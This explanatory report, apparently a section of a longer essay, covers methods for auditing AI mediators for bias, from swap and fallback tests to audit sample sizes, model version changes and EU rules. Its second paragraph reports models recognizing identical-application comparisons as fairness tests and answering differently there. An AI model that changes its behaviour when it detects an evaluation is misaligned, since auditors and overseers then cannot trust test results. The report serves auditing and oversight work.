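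Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models for bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. They also planted differences to check the method, which detected large effects reliably but not the smallest ones. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as the largest demographic effect, or more.

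Their study also shows two ways a swap test can go wrong. First, the models can recognize the test. When four identical applications with different names appeared side by side, the models ranked them all equal, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. They did so only 2 percent of the time when the applications also differed in quality. An auditor should therefore put each version of a case in a separate conversation and mix it with ordinary cases. Second, the groups being compared may have different applications. In part of the study with reworded instructions, accounting for this difference shrank an apparent racial gap from 0.32 points to 0.01. Both versions in a pair must therefore come from the same case.

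### Paired tests in negotiation and disputes

Researchers have been testing AI negotiation advice with swapped names since at least *What's in a Name?* (2024). The largest recent test is *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026). In its main experiment, the researchers asked four models 80,000 times to advise job candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, by between $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) and $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

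The models also ranked 25 job terms by priority. They put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although the candidates had said nothing about their families or preferences.

These models were advising one side, but a mediator with the same assumptions could do more damage. Suppose a woman negotiating a job values salary at 70 points and flexible hours at 30, and the employer has the same weights. A mediator that assumed she had the opposite priorities would propose that she get flexible hours and the employer get its way on salary. The deal would appear to be worth 70 points to each side, but it would be worth only 30 to her. The auditor should therefore also compare the mediator's estimates of each party's priorities with the true scores. A mediator that interviewed her properly might correct the assumption, but Born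 and colleagues' design could not test this.

An audit can also borrow measures from tests of AI systems as judges. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed details such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court, and had 16 models propose sentences. They measured how often the sentence changed, whether it changed in a consistent direction, and whether the models' errors were larger for some groups than for others. Models that changed their sentences more often tended to show less bias in a consistent direction, so a low score on one measure doesn't guarantee a low score on the others.

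The size of errors matters in mediation because errors that cancel out on average can still hurt the weaker party, which is less able to refuse a bad deal.

An auditor should also swap which party brings the dispute. *DRAssist* (2025) tested language models on domain name disputes and found that all of them tended to judge the complainant's case stronger. A mediator with this bias would tell respondents too often that they were likely to lose, which could push them to concede more.

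### Changing a fallback

A swap test checks that the deal stays the same when it should. A fallback test checks that it changes by the right amount when one side's power changes. Suppose the auditor lowers the retailer's fallback from 50 points to 10, the same as the supplier's, and leaves everything else alone. The correct change depends on the declared standard:

| Declared standard | Retailer and supplier, fallback of 50 | Retailer and supplier, fallback of 10 | Change for supplier |
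|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 70 and 70 | 70 and 70 | none |
| Nash | 72.9 and 63.3 | 70 and 70 | +6.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 77.8 and 51.7 | 70 and 70 | +18.3 |
| Equal gains | 82 and 42 | 70 and 70 | +28 |

Suppose the operator declared the Nash rule. If the supplier's payoff rose by 20 points, the mediator gave the retailer's fallback too much weight. If the payoff didn't change, the mediator ignored the fallback, which would help the supplier in this case but still break the declared rule.

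The auditor should calculate the correct deals for each case instead of relying on a general idea of which rule rewards power more. In the table, the Nash solution reacts less strongly to a bargaining advantage than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does, although *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) says it tends to react more strongly.

Testing two fallbacks is not enough either. Under the Nash rule, both companies get 70 points whenever the retailer's fallback is between 10 and about 44. An auditor who tried only 10 and 40 would see no change and might wrongly conclude that a mediator that followed the rule correctly was ignoring fallbacks. Adding a case with a fallback of 65, where the rule gives the retailer more than 70 points, would avoid this mistake.

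For this test, the auditor should compare payoffs rather than shares. If a mediator always proposed 70 points each, the supplier's share would still fall from 0.75 to 0.50 when the retailer's fallback fell, because the same deal would give the retailer a larger gain over its fallback.

The auditor can also change only what a party claims about its fallback. In a symmetric case, the retailer could claim without proof to have a better offer in one run, and the supplier could make the same claim in another. If the mediator's proposal shifts further toward the retailer in the first run than toward the supplier in the second, the mediator is giving more weight to the retailer's claim.

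Shah and colleagues ran a version of the fallback test on AI agents bargaining over a house, but without a mediator. They changed the fallback and the time pressure together, so their results can't show how much each mattered. An audit should change them one at a time.

### Comparing with human mediators and no mediator

A mediator can fall short of its declared standard and still help the weaker party. Suppose companies negotiating alone usually reach the deal worth 75 points to the retailer and 25 to the supplier, which gives the supplier a share of 0.375. An AI mediator that raised that share to 0.50 would still miss a Nash standard of 0.70. The operator should fix the mediator, but shutting it down would leave the supplier worse off.

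To make this comparison, the auditor would randomly assign people to negotiate alone, with an AI mediator or with a trained human mediator. Both kinds of mediator should have the same information and time. The auditor would need many human mediators, because a few might be unusually good or biased. In the Albuquerque court study, the gap between minority and Anglo claimants was larger with some pairs of mediators than with others. Comparing the AI mediator with novices, as in the jersey experiment, is a less demanding test.

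The no-mediator group also helps identify the source of a difference. If male negotiators get better terms than female negotiators even without a mediator, the gap with an AI mediator may come from the negotiators. If the gap is larger with the mediator, the mediator is probably adding to it. The swap tests can confirm this because they keep the parties' behavior the same.

### How many cases an audit needs

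The number of cases depends on how small a bias the auditor wants to detect and how much the results vary. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a change of 0.05 in the weaker party's share, which is about 4 points in the Nash deal. Suppose also that the differences between the two versions of a case have a standard deviation of 0.2. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual .05 significance level, the number of pairs is:

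n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² / 0.05² ≈ 126

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many pairs, or about 500. If the auditor tests four details and divides the significance level among them to limit false alarms, each detail needs about 180 pairs.

The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, so the auditor should replace it with a value measured in a pilot study. The pairs should come from many different cases. By running the retailer and supplier example 126 times, the auditor would measure bias precisely in that example but learn little about bias in disputes over divorce or unpaid wages. Some exact repeats are still useful because language models can give different answers to the same text, and the auditor needs to know how much of the variation is random.

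A result that isn't statistically significant does not prove that the mediator is unbiased. With 126 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.035 on either side of the estimated change. The auditor can therefore rule out a bias of 0.05 if the estimate is zero, but not if it is 0.02, because the interval then reaches 0.055.

The comparison with humans needs many more participants, because each pair of people can negotiate a case only once. If shares have a standard deviation of 0.2 in every group, detecting a difference of 0.05 between two groups takes about 252 agreements in each. Three groups would need 756 agreements and therefore at least 1,512 people, or more if some talks failed. That is over four times as many people as Yang and Nyarko recruited. A cheaper plan would use AI systems as the parties for the swap and fallback tests, and people only to look for larger differences.

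### When the results go out of date

An audit can go out of date, because most operators would rent their language model from a company that can change it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested models as startup investors in September 2025 and repeated the test about a year later. By then, two of the original four models had been retired and a third was no longer available in the same way. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes.

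A new version can also change who wins disputes. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the company in 86 percent of them, and the next version, Opus 4.8, did so in 95 percent. Eleven decisions changed, ten of them in the company's favor. If changes had been equally likely in both directions, a split this uneven would occur about 1 percent of the time.

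The test doesn't show that the newer version was biased. That version more consistently required customers to prove their claims with documents, which could be a reasonable rule but favors whoever keeps the records. The researchers also work for Kleros, a company that settles such disputes using human jurors. Even so, their result is a good reason to repeat an audit whenever the model changes instead of once a year. Facchini also recommends this, as well as recording which version produced each response.

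If an audit finds a bias, the operator should also test the remedy. Priest tried rewriting every complaint in the same plain style before the decision. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the gaps linked to education and social class by about 90 percent. With another system, it reversed two gaps, and it didn't make individual decisions more stable with either system. Taking a majority vote among several models, as the Kleros researchers suggest, may help less than expected. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes added little.

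### Obstacles in live use

In real mediation, the parties have no official scores, and if asked for them, they may give vague or exaggerated answers. One solution is for testers to pose as parties on the live service, using invented disputes with known payoffs.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that outside auditors can typically only send queries to a model and observe its decisions, and that their test cases must resemble the people the model serves. Many of those people may face a much stronger opponent. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems, 44.4 percent of disputes were between ordinary people and companies or other institutions. Testing only evenly matched parties would miss the situation in which bias matters most.

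Confidentiality makes real cases hard to study. Kim, in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, writes that dispute resolution relies on the caucus room remaining "a vault". But in the caucus, a mediator might discourage the supplier from asking for more, and the final agreement would not show it. The parties could let an auditor read their caucuses, but those who consent may differ from those who refuse. Alternatively, the auditor could run software on the operator's computers that releases only totals. This limits leaks, but the auditor must trust the operator to supply every case.

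An auditor can also use invented cases to test confidentiality. The auditor could change only something the supplier says in private, such as how many weeks of cash it has left, and compare what the mediator tells the retailer in each version. Some change in the proposal may be unavoidable, but a change in the mediator's questions to the retailer could be a leak.

An operator may also keep signed agreements but have no record of the talks that failed or what happened afterward. Partly because of such gaps, the Albuquerque researchers had to leave almost half of their mediated cases out of the comparison. If failed talks are left out, a mediator that drove away suppliers who resisted low offers might look fair, because only the cases that both sides found acceptable would remain. Operators should at least record every mediation that starts and the last proposal in each one.

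The operator may also depend on repeat customers, such as the retailer, for its income, which can bias the mediator even if nobody intends it. Suppose an operator tries two versions of its mediator and keeps the one with the higher renewal rate. If retailers decide whether to renew, the operator will tend to keep the version that gives them better deals. The Kleros researchers identify a more deliberate form, in which a company's contracts require that disputes be decided by a model the company knows will favor it.

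An auditor could test whether the mediator favors repeat customers by running the same case from a large customer's account and from a new one. The auditor should also compare successive versions of the mediator for a gradual shift toward repeat customers, since each change could be too small to notice on its own. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest, so the results will be more credible if someone else selects the auditor.

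### Who could require an audit

Compulsory audits already have a precedent. As Facchini notes, New York City has required employers since July 2023 to commission independent bias audits of AI tools they use in hiring. The European Union's AI Act might seem to do something similar for mediators, since its list of high-risk uses includes some in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court).

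The rules may require risk management, testing, documentation and a compliance assessment for high-risk systems. The law firm Arthur Cox says the EU has moved the deadline for this part of the list from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

However, most AI mediators would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions for inclusion. A dispute resolution body must use the system in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and the system must help interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts. The draft excludes procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a nonbinding recommendation. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that arbitration will usually qualify as high-risk and mediation usually won't.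 AI tools that the parties or their lawyers use for themselves also fall outside the category.

It is not entirely clear which AI mediators the Act covers. The Commission notes that EU law lets parties ask a court to make a mediated agreement enforceable, with the same effect as a judgment. A system could then help produce an outcome with legal effects even though both sides agreed to it voluntarily. It would still have to meet the second condition. An AI mediator that predicts what a court would decide might do so, but one that only suggests trading delivery for payment probably would not. The Act could therefore cover a mediator that tells the supplier its legal case is weak, but not one that gives the retailer nearly all of the gains.

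In the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026), a group of arbitration bodies asked the Commission to narrow the category by excluding organizations that only administer proceedings, including mediation. That exclusion is reasonable for software that schedules meetings, but a system that drafts the settlement terms does much more than administer proceedings.

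The Commission's draft describes a separate protection for consumers. Under 2025 changes to EU rules on consumer disputes, dispute resolution bodies must tell the parties about automated decision-making, and the parties can ask for a human to review the outcome. This could help a customer who already suspects unfair treatment, but it is less useful against a small bias that appears only across hundreds of cases.

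Professional standards cover more mediations but require less measurement. UMass Amherst (2026) describes new AI guidance from two organizations for online dispute resolution. The guidance builds on standards that the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2025. It calls for human oversight and disclosure, and includes a checklist for judging AI tools, including their fairness. A mediator could complete the checklist carefully and still not know how the tool divides gains. Under Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, mediators should also disclose the technology they use, get the parties' informed consent, and let them opt out.

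Professional bodies may also struggle to judge individual products. The United Kingdom Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) sets out principles instead of assessing each tool, because there are too many and they change too quickly. In the United States, three organizations' main code for mediators was written in 1994 and updated in 2005, and a joint committee is now reviewing the updated version. The American Arbitration Association's *Mediation Standards of Conduct* notes that some mediators see such codes as guidance and others see them as minimum requirements, and an audit rule would fit only the second view.

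Courts are in a better position to impose conditions on operators. The New York State Unified Court System's *Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2026) apply to every mediator in the mediation programs connected to its trial courts. A court system like this could refuse to send cases to an AI mediator until the operator had declared its standard and published an independent audit of the current version. It could also supply the records of failed talks that a private operator might not keep. Outside the courts, the retailer and the supplier could put the same conditions in their contract, although the supplier may lack the bargaining power to get them.
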